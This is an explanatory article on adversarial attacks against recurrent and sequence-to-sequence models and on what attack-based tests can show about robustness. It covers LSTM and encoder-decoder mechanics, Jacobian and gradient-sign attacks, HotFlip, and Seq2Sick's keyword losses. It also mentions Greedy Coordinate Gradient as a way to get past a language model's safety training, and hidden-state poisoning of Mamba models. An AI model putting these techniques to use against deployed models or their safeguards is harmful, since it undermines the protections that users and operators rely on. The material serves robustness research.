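# Adversarial attacks on recurrent and sequence-to-sequence models, and what such tests can and cannot show about robustness

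## Recurrent networks, adversarial inputs and what a robustness claim says

An adversarial attack on a sequence model is a small, deliberate change to its text or audio input, meant to make the model give a wrong output or one the attacker has chosen. Sequence models include recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, and sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one sequence into another, as in translation or speech transcription. Most early research on adversarial attacks dealt with image classifiers. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) extended these attacks to recurrent networks and reversed a network's classifications of film reviews by replacing some of the words.

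Researchers also often use an attack's success rate, or the size of the input change it needs, to measure a model's robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that this measurement depends on the attack as well as the model. How far their objection applies depends on how the model works and what a claim of robustness means.

### Recurrence and the LSTM

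A recurrent network carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory, from each step to the next. Write x(t) for the input at step t and h(t) for the hidden state after that step. The rule is then

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)),

with the same function f at every step, however long the sequence. In the simplest version, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set it out, the network multiplies the old state by one matrix of weights and the new input by another, adds the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A classifier turns the last hidden state, or the average of all of them, into probabilities for the possible labels.

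An attacker who changes the third word of a text alters h(3) and, through it, every later state, so a small disturbance may grow or fade on its way to the output. Because f repeats, anyone who has the weights can unroll the network, writing it out as a long chain with one copy of f for each step, and calculate how sensitive the output is to each input. Engineers also use unrolling to train such networks.

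Simple recurrent networks hold on to distant information badly. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full". To predict "were", a network has to keep the plural "flights" in its state past the singular "airline", which stands nearer. During training, moreover, the error signal travels backwards through one multiplication after another and often dwindles to nothing. The usual remedy is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which dates from 1997. It carries a second list of numbers, the cell state c(t), and it regulates that memory with gates. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates afresh at each step and multiplies into another list, entry by entry. A value near 1 lets the corresponding entry through, and a value near 0 erases it. With word names in place of the customary single letters, the equations that Ko,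 Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, work with are these:

```
forget(t) = σ(W1 x(t) + U1 h(t−1) + b1)
add(t)    = σ(W2 x(t) + U2 h(t−1) + b2)
out(t)    = σ(W3 x(t) + U3 h(t−1) + b3)
new(t)    = tanh(W4 x(t) + U4 h(t−1) + b4)

c(t) = forget(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + add(t) ⊙ new(t)
h(t) = out(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t))
```

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps numbers to between 0 and 1, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the W, U and b terms are learned weights. Suppose one entry of the cell state is 2.0, the forget gate is 0.9, the add gate is 0.5 and the new content is −0.4. The entry becomes 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6, so most of the memory survives. If the forget gate is 0.1 instead, the entry becomes 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and the memory is gone. The input x(t) helps to set all the gates, so whoever controls the input has some control over what the network retains. According to Ko and colleagues,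 one of the main difficulties in proving anything about an LSTM is that its gates multiply states that themselves depend on earlier gates.

### Encoders, decoders and the choice of the next word

Unlike a label, which is a single choice from a fixed list, a translation can be any length, and its words need not line up with those of the original. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, handled this with two LSTMs. The first, the encoder, reads the source sentence, and its final state summarizes the sentence in 8,000 numbers, whatever the sentence's length. The second, the decoder, starts from that summary and produces the translation one word at a time, using each word it produces as input to the next step. On English-to-French translation the system scored 34.8 on BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences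 it shares with a human reference. An older statistical system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.3.

The fixed summary is a bottleneck because everything about a long sentence has to pass through it. Attention removes this bottleneck by giving the decoder a weighted average of all the encoder's hidden states at each output step. The weights change from step to step, so different parts of the source can matter more for different output words.

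At every step the decoder computes a raw score, called a logit, for each word in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding picks the word with the largest logit. To change a word under greedy decoding, an attacker has to make another word's logit larger than the original word's, and many attacks directly target the difference between these two logits.

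Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A, which leads to a sentence of probability 0.18, while starting with B gives 0.36. The decoder cannot try every sentence, because a vocabulary of 80,000 words allows about 10^49 sequences of ten words. Beam search is the usual compromise. The decoder keeps a few partial sentences, extends each by every possible word and discards all but the most probable few. Sutskever and colleagues' combination of five LSTMs scored 33.0 with a beam of one, 34.5 with a beam of two and 34.8 with a beam of twelve.

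The output ends when the decoder generates a special end-of-sequence token, which is a candidate at every step alongside ordinary words. An attacker can therefore target the length of an output as well as its content. One wrong word early in a translation can also change everything after it, because the decoder takes its own previous word as input at each step. In training it usually receives the correct previous word instead, and Jurafsky and Martin note that in use its output tends to drift further from the reference as it goes on.

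### Where these models stand in 2026

Transformers have replaced LSTMs for most of this work, and *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls them the industry standard. They connect all positions of a sequence through attention and carry no hidden state from step to step. The first Transformer was an encoder-decoder. Decoder-only models have since taken over most general-purpose tasks, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), though encoder-decoders keep advantages where input and output are clearly distinct. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation system for more than 1,600 languages, comes in both decoder-only and encoder-decoder versions. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had large language models draft a pool of candidate translations and then vote on them in pairs.

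Encoder-decoder models are still widely used in speech recognition. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, whose ranking covered 86 systems by March 2026, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found the lowest average error rates in systems that combine a Conformer encoder (a Transformer with added convolution layers) with a Transformer decoder. In their tally of open systems, which counts hybrids twice, 44 of 78 entries use a Transformer or a large language model as the decoder. The results on LSTM translators and recognisers are therefore largely of historical interest where they concern those particular networks. But newer systems still decode token by token, so it remains difficult to define what counts as a wrong sentence.

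Recurrence itself has come back by another road. State space models such as Mamba keep a hidden state of constant size, which makes long inputs cheap. In Mamba-2 the update is

h(t) = α(t) h(t−1) + γ(t) B(t) x(t),

where α(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current input. It plays much the same part as a forget gate. Lahoti and colleagues describe large hybrid models that mix such layers with attention and match pure Transformers at lower cost. The old weakness may have returned too: Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, found short phrases that overwrite much of what a Mamba model's state held.

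### Text, sound and what an attacker may change

A text model first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts until words of similar use lie near one another. The film-review classifier of Papernot and colleagues had a dictionary of 10,000 words and gave each word 128 numbers. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which direction to move an embedding to increase the model's error most. But the only valid points in that 128-dimensional space are the 10,000 words and one placeholder for everything outside the dictionary, so a small step almost always ends where there is no word. Because text is discrete in this sense, the attacker must replace one word with another, and even the smallest possible change may be obvious to any reader.

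A digital sound recording is a list of samples, commonly 16,000 per second, and each sample takes one of 65,536 levels. These levels are discrete, like words, but they lie so close together that an attacker can treat them as continuous and shift every sample by an inaudible amount. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) draws the same contrast between text and images. Most pixels of an image can change without anyone noticing, while an attack on a sentence should change as few words as possible.

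An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong output or one the attacker chose. Before testing a model, researchers have to define how small the change must be and which outputs count as wrong or chosen. They do this in a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve.

A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without using the parameters, either by querying the model and using its outputs or by training a substitute model and attacking that. Le Mercier and colleagues consider both. Their black-box attacker is an average chatbot user who writes triggers in plain language. Their white-box attacker is anyone who has downloaded an open model, or a company's own testers.

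The perturbation budget limits how much an attack can change the input. For text, it is often a count, such as two replaced words. For sound, it may limit the largest change to any single sample (the ℓ∞ norm) or the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm). Budgets in different units cannot be compared, and a small budget does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same. Replacing "now" with "not" changes only one word, but the model should then answer differently.

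An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a output the attacker has chosen. Both goals are easy to define for a classifier. For a translation model, Cheng and colleagues observe that the untargeted goal is almost too easy, because swapping "the" for "a" somewhere in the output would count as success. But changing a single word can also matter a great deal, as when "hilft" (helps) is replaced with "verhaftet" (arrests) in their example of a German sentence about a policeman and some protesters. Papernot and colleagues count an attack on sequence outputs as successful if the output comes within a set distance of the one the attacker wants. Ko and colleagues limit their proofs to classifiers because a mistake is hard to define for other models.

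### A claim about every input

Let x be an input and S the set of all inputs that the budget allows an attacker to make from it. To call a model F robust at x is to assert that

for every x′ in S, the output F(x′) is acceptable.

A classifier's output usually counts as "acceptable" if the label does not change. *CNN-Cert* (2018), a method for certifying image networks, states its guarantee this way. A robustness claim about a translation model has no definite meaning until someone specifies which outputs are acceptable.

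The claim covers every x′ in S, so a single x′ with an unacceptable output refutes it, however the attacker found it. Proving the claim is much harder. An attack that finds nothing has examined only some members of S, so the claim may be true or the search may have been too weak to find a counterexample. With text, one could in principle examine every member of S. For a 71-word review and a 10,000-word dictionary, there are 709,929 ways to replace exactly one word, and a computer can run the model on all of them. If the label never changes, this proves the claim for one-word replacements. But there are about 248 billion ways to replace exactly two words.

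The minimum adversarial distortion, d*, is the size of the smallest change to an input x that makes the model fail. The model is robust at x under a given budget exactly when d* is larger than the budget. Computing d* exactly is rarely feasible. Ko and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard even for feed-forward networks with the common ReLU activation, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers can instead bound d* from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because d* can be no larger than the change the attack made. A certificate, which is a proof that no change up to a certain size can make the model fail, gives a lower bound.

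In an invented example, an attack on a recording succeeds with a change of size 0.30, and a certificate covers all changes up to 0.05. The size of the smallest successful change, d*, is then greater than 0.05 and at most 0.30. The model is robust on this recording under a budget of 0.04 but not under a budget of 0.30. Its robustness under a budget of 0.15 is unknown. A better attack might succeed at 0.12, which would show that the model is not robust under that budget, or a tighter proof might cover changes up to 0.20, which would show that it is. If a second attack looks for a successful change below 0.20 and finds none, both bounds stay the same, because the attack has produced neither a successful change nor a proof that none exists.

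The lower bound has to come from a fact about all of S. Weng and colleagues derive a bound from how fast the model's scores can change. Suppose the correct label leads its closest rival by 2 points, and its lead over any other label cannot shrink by more than 40 points per unit of change anywhere near x. Then no change smaller than 2/40 = 0.05 can erase the lead. The maximum rate, 40 in this example, is hard to determine. Weng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of gradients, which is fast enough for large networks. But a sample can miss the steepest place, and Ko and colleagues point out that the resulting score is therefore not a guaranteed lower bound.

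Tests usually report percentages over many inputs, which put bounds on how many of those inputs are robust. If an attack succeeds within the budget on 70 of 100 recordings, and a certificate proves that 10 of the others are robust, then between 10 and 30 of the recordings are robust. The remaining 20 survived one attack but may or may not be robust.

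## Gradient attacks on LSTM text classifiers

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how strongly each part of the input affects the output, and then change the parts that matter most. By 2016 researchers had several attacks of this kind on image classifiers, whose calculations run straight from input to output. A recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into itself, so a diagram of its calculation contains a cycle. The chain rule multiplies derivatives along the paths from input to output, and it cannot be applied directly to a cycle. Papernot and colleagues had to remove the cycle before they could use the image attacks on text.

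### Unfolding the network

They did so by unrolling the network, which they call computational graph unfolding. Substituting the rule h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)) into itself gives, for three steps,

h(3) = f(f(f(h(0), x(1)), x(2)), x(3)).

Each copy of f passes its result only forwards, so the chain rule works here as it does on any feed-forward network.

The attack uses the network's Jacobian, a table of derivatives. The entry for input step i and output step j is ∂y(j)/∂x(i), the rate at which the output at step j changes with the input at step i. Take a simple recurrent network, with single numbers in place of lists:

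```
h(t) = φ(w h(t−1) + w_in x(t) + b)
y(t) = φ(w_out h(t) + b_out)
```

Here φ is a non-linear function such as tanh. Let s(t) be the slope of φ in the first line at step t, and r(t) its slope in the second. A small change in x(i) changes h(i) by s(i) w_in times as much. Each later step multiplies the change in the state by s(t) w, and the output multiplies it by r(j) w_out. For i no later than j, the result is

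∂y(j)/∂x(i) = r(j) w_out × [s(j) w] × … × [s(i+1) w] × s(i) w_in.

Each step between i and j contributes one bracketed factor. If i is later than j, the derivative is zero, because an input cannot affect an earlier output. When the state is a list of numbers, w becomes a matrix.

The same product also determines how well a recurrent network learns. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) showed when it shrinks or grows in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. Without the non-linear function, the influence of distant steps shrinks toward zero if the matrix's largest eigenvalue (the most it can repeatedly stretch a vector per step) is below 1. That influence can grow without limit only if the eigenvalue is above 1.

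One example is a network with a single hidden number, h(t) = tanh(w h(t−1) + x(t)). If the inputs are near zero, the slope of tanh is close to 1, and the sensitivities of h(3) to the three inputs are about w², w and 1. If an attacker adds 0.1 to every input, the Jacobian predicts that h(3) will shift by 0.1 times the sum of these sensitivities. The last column gives the true shift when the state and all inputs start at zero.

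| w | x(1) | x(2) | x(3) | Predicted shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.175 | 0.173 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.436 |

The last input matters most when w = 0.5, and the first matters most when w = 1.5. The prediction is worse in the second row because the state moves further from zero, where tanh is flatter. Over ten steps, the sensitivity to the first input would be about 0.002 for w = 0.5 and about 38 for w = 1.5, though the figure of 38 holds only for very small changes because tanh never exceeds 1.

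Papernot and colleagues also used the Jacobian to alter chosen parts of an output sequence. They trained a small recurrent network on 100 artificial pairs of sequences, each ten steps long, in which every output depended strongly on an input one or two steps earlier. To change output step j alone, the attacker looks for input steps where the derivative of output j is large and the derivatives of the other outputs are small. In the one sequence they showed, large changes at input steps 4 and 6 altered the targeted values at output steps 5 and 8. They left measurements over many sequences to later work.

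### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest way to turn derivatives into an attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let L be the loss, a number that is large when the model's output fits the correct answer y badly. The fast gradient sign method computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L),

where ∇L is the list of derivatives of L with respect to each input number. Every number moves by exactly ε, up if that increases the loss and down if it does not. Adding 0.1 to every input in the example above is this attack with ε = 0.1, aimed at making h(3) larger. If w were −0.5, the sensitivities would be 0.25, −0.5 and 1. The attacker would then lower x(2) and raise the other two, for a predicted shift of 0.175, whereas raising all three would give only 0.075.

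Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the method's success to many small changes adding up. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attack that changes each input by ε changes the output by εmn. For a second of sound with 16,000 samples and m = 0.1, changing each sample by 0.001 changes the output by 1.6. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less because its effects mostly cancel. The researchers argue that neural networks, including LSTMs, share this weakness because their designers keep them close to linear to make training easier. Their experiments were on images, and with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87% of a standard set of small photographs.

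Papernot and colleagues observe that the method carries over to a recurrent network if the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. Words are discrete, so the shifted embeddings correspond to no word, though the model can still take them as input. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes an attack by Miyato and colleagues that perturbs the word embeddings of an LSTM classifier and leaves the sentence itself unchanged, which means nobody can produce the perturbed input by typing.

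Rounding each point to the nearest word does not help much. After a small step, the nearest word is usually the original one, so the text stays the same. After a large step, every word may change, and *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) describes the result of such a method as "word-salad". A text attacker has to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with.

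### The word-replacement loop

Papernot and colleagues made this choice with a short loop. F is the classifier, x the original review and J the Jacobian:

```
1  y ← F(x)
2  x* ← x
3  while F(x*) = y:
4      select a word position i in x*
5      find the dictionary word z for which
       sign(x*[i] − z) is closest to sign(J(x)[i, y])
6      x*[i] ← z
7  return x*
```

Line 1 records the classifier's label for the review, and line 2 makes a working copy. Line 3 repeats the steps below it until the label changes. Line 4 picks a position in the text but does not specify how.

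Line 5 chooses the replacement word. J(x)[i, y] holds 128 derivatives, one for each number in the embedding of word i. Each derivative gives the rate at which the score of the current label y rises with that number. To lower the score, the attacker wants each number to move against the sign of its derivative. The difference x*[i] − z is positive wherever the new word has the smaller number, so the best replacement is the word for which the signs of this difference most closely match those of the derivatives. Line 6 inserts that word. Because the classifier has only two labels, lowering the score of one raises the probability of the other. The derivatives are those of the logits, which Papernot and colleagues found more stable to calculate than those of the probabilities.

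In an invented example with three numbers per word, the current word is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and the signs of the derivatives are (+, −, +). Subtracting word A, (0.1, 0.3, −0.2), from the current word gives (0.3, −0.5, 0.3), which matches all three signs. Subtracting word B, (−0.9, −0.3, 0.2), gives (1.3, 0.1, −0.1), which matches only the first, so the loop picks A.

The loop uses only the signs of the derivatives, not their sizes. As written, it also computes the derivatives on the original review every time, even after several words have changed. Nothing limits the number of replacements or guarantees that the loop will end. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) points out that nothing keeps the new text similar to the old.

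Papernot and colleagues trained an LSTM that averages its hidden states over a review and turns the average into two probabilities. They then ran the loop on 2,000 reviews with an average length of 71.06 words. Although the loop is crude, it changed the label of every review, replacing 9.18 words on average, or about one word in eight. For example, replacing "I" with "Excellent" in "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" made the model classify the review as positive.

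Papernot and colleagues attacked the same reviews they had used to train the network. Before the attack, it classified all of these correctly, but only 78.21% of 500 test reviews. The word embeddings alone held 1.28 million numbers, against roughly 142,000 words of training text, so the network probably memorised much of that text. Papernot and colleagues give no success rate for attacks on unseen reviews. A memorised review might be harder to flip than a new one because the network classifies it with more confidence, or easier because the classification depends on a few incidental words. They also report no comparison with random word replacements, which would show how much the Jacobian contributed.

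For these reviews, 9.18 is an upper bound on the average number of replacements needed. The loop ignores the size of every derivative, so it is unlikely to have found the minimum.

### HotFlip's estimate of the best swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, put the sizes back in. They worked mainly with characters and wrote each one as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for that character. Changing character a to character b then adds −1 in the place for a and +1 in the place for b. To first order, meaning that the loss continues in a straight line from where it is now, the change in loss is

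∂L/∂x(b) − ∂L/∂x(a).

One run of the model and one backward pass for the derivatives are enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at every position. This saves even more computation when replacing words, since testing every single-word replacement in a 71-word review would take about 710,000 runs.

For a word model, the estimate is the dot product of the derivatives with respect to the embedding and the difference between the new and old embeddings. If the derivatives in the invented example are 2.0, −0.1 and 0.1, word A would lower the current label's score by an estimated 0.68, and word B by 2.58. The sign rule chose A because it counts all three embedding entries equally, although nearly all the effect comes from the first.

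The estimate can still be wrong because replacing a word changes the input by a large step, while the derivative gives only the slope at the starting point. Suppose the attacker's gain is tanh(3u) + 2v, with u and v starting at zero. One replacement word raises u by 1 and another raises v by 1. The estimated gains are 3 and 2, so the first word looks better. But tanh levels off, so the true gains are 0.995 and 2.

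Each swap also changes how much the others help the attack. If a new word lowers a forget gate in an LSTM from 0.9 to 0.1, an earlier replacement that acted through the corresponding entry of the cell state loses most of its effect. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recalculate the derivatives after every change and use beam search to keep several partly altered texts as candidates.

They tested the attack on a news classifier that builds word representations from characters and passes them to a two-layer LSTM. The attacker could change up to 10% of an article's characters. They used a tenth of the test set, and for more than 90% of those articles the beam search made the classifier give a wrong label a probability of at least 0.9. When a probability of 0.5 was enough, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the label from World,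 at 57%, to Sci/Tech, at 95%. This experiment is better evidence about new text than the film-review experiment, because it used test articles and the classifier misclassified only 8.27% of unaltered ones.

Ebrahimi and colleagues retrained the classifier on altered articles, and the attack's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%. To save time, they made the training examples by applying all the flips that looked best at once, using a single set of derivatives. They attribute the remaining failures mainly to the beam search, which is a stronger attack than the one used in training.

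Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional classifier of film-review sentences by replacing words, allowing only replacements likely to preserve the meaning. One or two swaps were enough to cause an error in 41 sentences, 2% of those the model had classified correctly. Papernot and colleagues reached 100%, but their attack had no such restriction and no limit on the number of words replaced, so the two rates are a poor basis for comparing the networks.

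How often the estimate ranks the best swap first depends on the model. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) tested it on dense retrievers, networks that match search queries to passages. The best swap ranked first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Attackers therefore commonly use the estimate to shortlist swaps. The attack in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) calculates the true loss for the 50 highest-ranked candidates at each position.

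The same estimate underlies Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method for finding prompts that get past a language model's safety training. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) examined the estimate on the language model Gemma 2 2B while searching for text that strongly activates chosen features inside the model. Helpful swaps among the method's candidates were spread almost evenly over the estimate's ranking, though the largest gains were concentrated near the top. When candidates came from the model's own word predictions, many helpful swaps ranked at the very bottom, and most of these were punctuation and formatting.

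A gradient attack can thus miss a change that would have worked. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) compares attacks on an LSTM that sorted Yahoo! questions and answers into ten topics with 70.84% accuracy. A greedy search that only queries the model succeeded more often than a version of the fast gradient sign method adapted to words.

### Attacking while the sequence is still arriving

All the gradient attacks so far need the complete input before they begin. Someone who wants to disturb live speech or a sensor signal has only what has arrived up to that moment. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, approached this as a problem in control theory. They treat the hidden state as a point moving through space and the input as the force that steers it. For each label there is a region where the state should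 end up, and a function V(h) that grows as the state moves away from the correct region. At each step the attacker adds

d(t) = α · sign(∂V/∂x(t)),

where α limits the size of the change and the derivative measures how the current input pushes the state at that moment. The calculation needs only the present input and the present, already disturbed state. Earlier perturbations count through that state, and the total cost grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

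This attacker takes the largest immediate gain and does not plan ahead. To see what planning would add, Deka and colleagues also chose the whole perturbation δ at once, by optimal control. They minimised

−V(h(T)) + ∫ δ(s)ᵀ R δ(s) ds,

where T is the end of the sequence. The first term rewards a final state far from the correct region, and the second penalises large perturbations, with R setting the price. The test network had two hidden numbers and sorted sine waves by their period. On one randomly generated wave, both attacks produced the wrong label with over 94% confidence, and their perturbations changed sign at about the same times. One wave and two hidden numbers are too little to show that planning never helps.

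Deka and colleagues also proved that if the network amplifies small differences between states, some perturbation drives the disturbed state steadily away from the original one. For the network h(t) = tanh(w h(t−1) + x(t)), amplification means that w times the slope of tanh exceeds 1. With w = 1.5 and no input, this holds near h = 0, but the product is only 0.27 near h = 1. No value of w meets the condition for every state between −1 and 1, because a weight large enough to amplify small differences also pushes tanh into its flat part. Even if the state keeps moving away, the classifier may still assign the correct label.

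The experiments are therefore the better evidence. A simple recurrent network that read images of handwritten digits row by row correctly classified 96% of 10,000 test images. Its accuracy fell to 61% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05, and to 30% at 0.1. Against a network that recognised activities from motion sensors, the attack changed the label of every tested recording of sitting or standing that the network had classified correctly, but of only 21% of such recordings of lying down.

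There is much less evidence on text. Deka and colleagues trained an LSTM on film reviews, reaching 82.7% test accuracy, and showed two altered reviews. Their attack goes through a review once, from the first word to the last. At each position, the language model GPT-2 helps suggest 20 words that fit the preceding four. Among those that lie in the direction of the computed perturbation, the attack picks the one nearest to the original word. In the negative review, "this film is really bad" became "this film is really fantastic", and the classifier labelled the altered review positive with 97.88% confidence. Deka and colleagues acknowledge that, with only 20 candidates, one could simply try each word and check the classifier's output.

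Attacking an LSTM without seeing the rest of the sequence is harder than in the one-number example, because the gates at later steps depend on inputs that have not yet arrived. A well-chosen change at step 10 is lost if the word at step 11 closes the forget gate. *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (2022) treats this as the central problem. Each perturbation affects the loss at every later step through the hidden state, so the attacker cannot calculate the best one without knowing the future inputs.

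## Gradient attacks on translation and summarization models

An attacker only has to lower one score to flip a film review's classification from positive to negative. A translation or summarization model selects from its whole vocabulary at every step, so an attack on it first needs a definition of success. The easiest goal is to change the output in any way. Cheng and colleagues left this goal out of their experiments because their method, Seq2Sick, can reach it every time. The hardest goal is to produce one exact sentence, which may be impossible for some sentences whatever the input. Seq2Sick's two goals lie in between: changing the output word at every position (the non-overlapping attack) and making a few chosen words appear somewhere in the output (the keyword attack).

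### Losses for a sequence of words

Write z(t, w) for the logit of word w at output position t, and s(t) for the word the model originally chose there. The non-overlapping attack minimises

```
L = Σ over t of  max{ −ε,  z(t, s(t)) − max over w ≠ s(t) of z(t, w) }
```

The difference inside the braces is the original word's lead over the highest-scoring other word. Suppose the leads at three positions are 3.0, 0.4 and −5.0, so that only the third word has changed. Without the floor of −ε, the attack could keep lowering the loss by pushing the third lead down to −10 without changing the first two words. With ε = 1, the third term stops at −1 and has no gradient, so the attack can lower the loss only by reducing the first two leads. A larger ε gives a more confident wrong output but takes more iterations.

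This loss compares the outputs position by position, so a word that moves counts as changed. In one of the published successful attacks, "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" became "a vision for the world", which keeps "a", "the" and "world" in new positions.

For the keyword attack, the position does not matter. Each keyword k(i) needs to become the top word at one position, whichever is easiest:

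```
L = Σ over i of  min over t of  max{ −ε,  max over w ≠ k(i) of z(t, w) − z(t, k(i)) }
```

With several keywords, this loss has a problem that Cheng and colleagues call keyword collision. In the invented example below, each number shows how far a keyword trails the leading word at that position.

| Keyword | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| police | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
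| arrest | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both keywords have their smallest gap at position 1, but only one word can have the highest score there. Even after "police" scores highest, the gap for "arrest" may be small, and raising the score for "arrest" would displace "police" again. Seq2Sick therefore masks any position where a keyword already scores highest, setting the gap there to infinity. The smallest remaining gap for "arrest" is then 1.5, at position 2. The printed formula applies the mask to every keyword, including the one that already scores highest at that position, but the explanation applies it only to keywords that don't yet score highest at any position.

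### Staying on real words

Let x(i) be the embedding of input word i and δ(i) the change to it. The full objective is

L(X + δ) + λ1 Σ ‖δ(i)‖ + λ2 Σ min over w of ‖x(i) + δ(i) − w‖,

where w ranges over the embeddings of real words, and every x(i) + δ(i) has to be one of these embeddings. To satisfy this condition, Seq2Sick uses projected gradient descent. It takes a gradient step, moves each altered embedding to the nearest real word, and repeats. Each new gradient thus comes from a sentence that someone could type.

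The λ1 term is a group lasso, which keeps the number of changed words small. A more common penalty is the squared length of the change, but its gradient shrinks with the change, so it rarely brings any change to exactly zero. Suppose two words have changes of length 1.0 and 0.2. A squared penalty might shrink both by 30%, to 0.7 and 0.14, and both words would still differ from the originals. The group lasso subtracts a fixed amount from each length, say 0.3, stopping at zero. The first change shrinks to 0.7 and the second becomes zero.

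Cheng and colleagues call the λ2 term gradient regularization. They found that the attack often drifted into regions of the embedding space where even the nearest word was far away. The term keeps the search close to real text by penalising the distance to the nearest word.

### Results for one, two and three keywords

Cheng and colleagues attacked LSTM encoder-decoders with attention. They trained the summarizer on 380,000 pairs of news texts and headlines from the Gigaword collection, and the German-English translation model on 453,000 sentence pairs. They tested summarization on Gigaword and on two smaller news collections, DUC2003 and DUC2004, and translation on short picture captions from Multi30k. They chose the keywords at random from the output vocabulary, excluding words such as "a" and "the". The table gives the success rate, with the average number of changed input words in brackets.

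| Test set | Inputs | Average length | One keyword | Two keywords | Three keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 1,000 | 30.1 words | 99.8% (2.04) | 96.5% (4.96) | 43.0% (8.86) |
| DUC2003 | 624 | 35.5 words | 99.6% (2.25) | 87.6% (5.57) | 38.3% (9.35) |
| DUC2004 | 500 | 35.6 words | 99.6% (2.21) | 87.8% (5.1) | 37.4% (9.3) |
| Multi30k | 500 | 11.5 words | 100% (1.8) | 91.0% (4.0) | 69.6% (5.3) |

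The non-overlapping attack succeeded on 84% to 86% of the summaries with two or three words changed, and on 89.4% of the translations with an average of 3.5 words changed.

The group lasso penalizes changing words but does not limit how many can change. For three keywords in translation, the attack changed 5.3 words in captions that average 11.5, close to half the sentence, which few people would call a small perturbation. The one-keyword results are much stronger evidence of a weakness, since changing about two words in thirty was enough on Gigaword.

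### The same goal with a worse search

Cheng and colleagues tried a simpler method on Gigaword before settling on projection at every step. They let the embeddings move freely until the optimization finished, then replaced each one with the nearest real word. This failed on all 100 inputs they tested. They do not state how many keywords the trial used, but the projected method succeeded on 43.0% of inputs even with three keywords.

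As with attacks on text classifiers, rounding to real words only at the end can change many words at once and undo the progress of the unconstrained search. Projecting at every step avoids this because each new step starts from real words.

A tester who ran only the simpler attack would have recorded a 0% success rate and might have called the summarizer robust. That attack failed because its search was weak. Better searches made the summarizer output the keywords by changing a few words of the input.

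He and Glass (2018) also found, in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, that a gradient search can succeed with continuous vectors but fail with actual words. They trained LSTM dialogue models on conversations in which users get help with the Ubuntu operating system. They then collected 500 replies that a model had given to test inputs, so a suitable input existed for each reply, and searched for inputs that would produce them. When the embeddings could move freely, the search produced 95% of the replies. A second version optimized the one-hot vectors, with a penalty to keep them close to real words. It produced 63.4% of the replies, but 0% once the vectors were rounded to actual words.

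Their own algorithm, gibbs-enum, tries only inputs made of real words. It takes one input position at a time, uses the gradient to shortlist 100 words, runs the model on each and keeps the best. It sweeps through the sentence until nothing improves, and repeats the search from ten random starting inputs. On the same 500 replies, it succeeded for 82.8% with the attention model and 65% with a model that passes only the encoder's last state to the decoder. All of these targets were certainly reachable, so even this much better search missed 17% and 35% of them.

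### Does a huge output space protect the model?

Despite the success rates of their attacks, Cheng and colleagues concluded that sequence-to-sequence models are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers. They reasoned that the almost infinite output space makes it hard to force a particular sentence, and that the discrete input makes changes easy for people to see.

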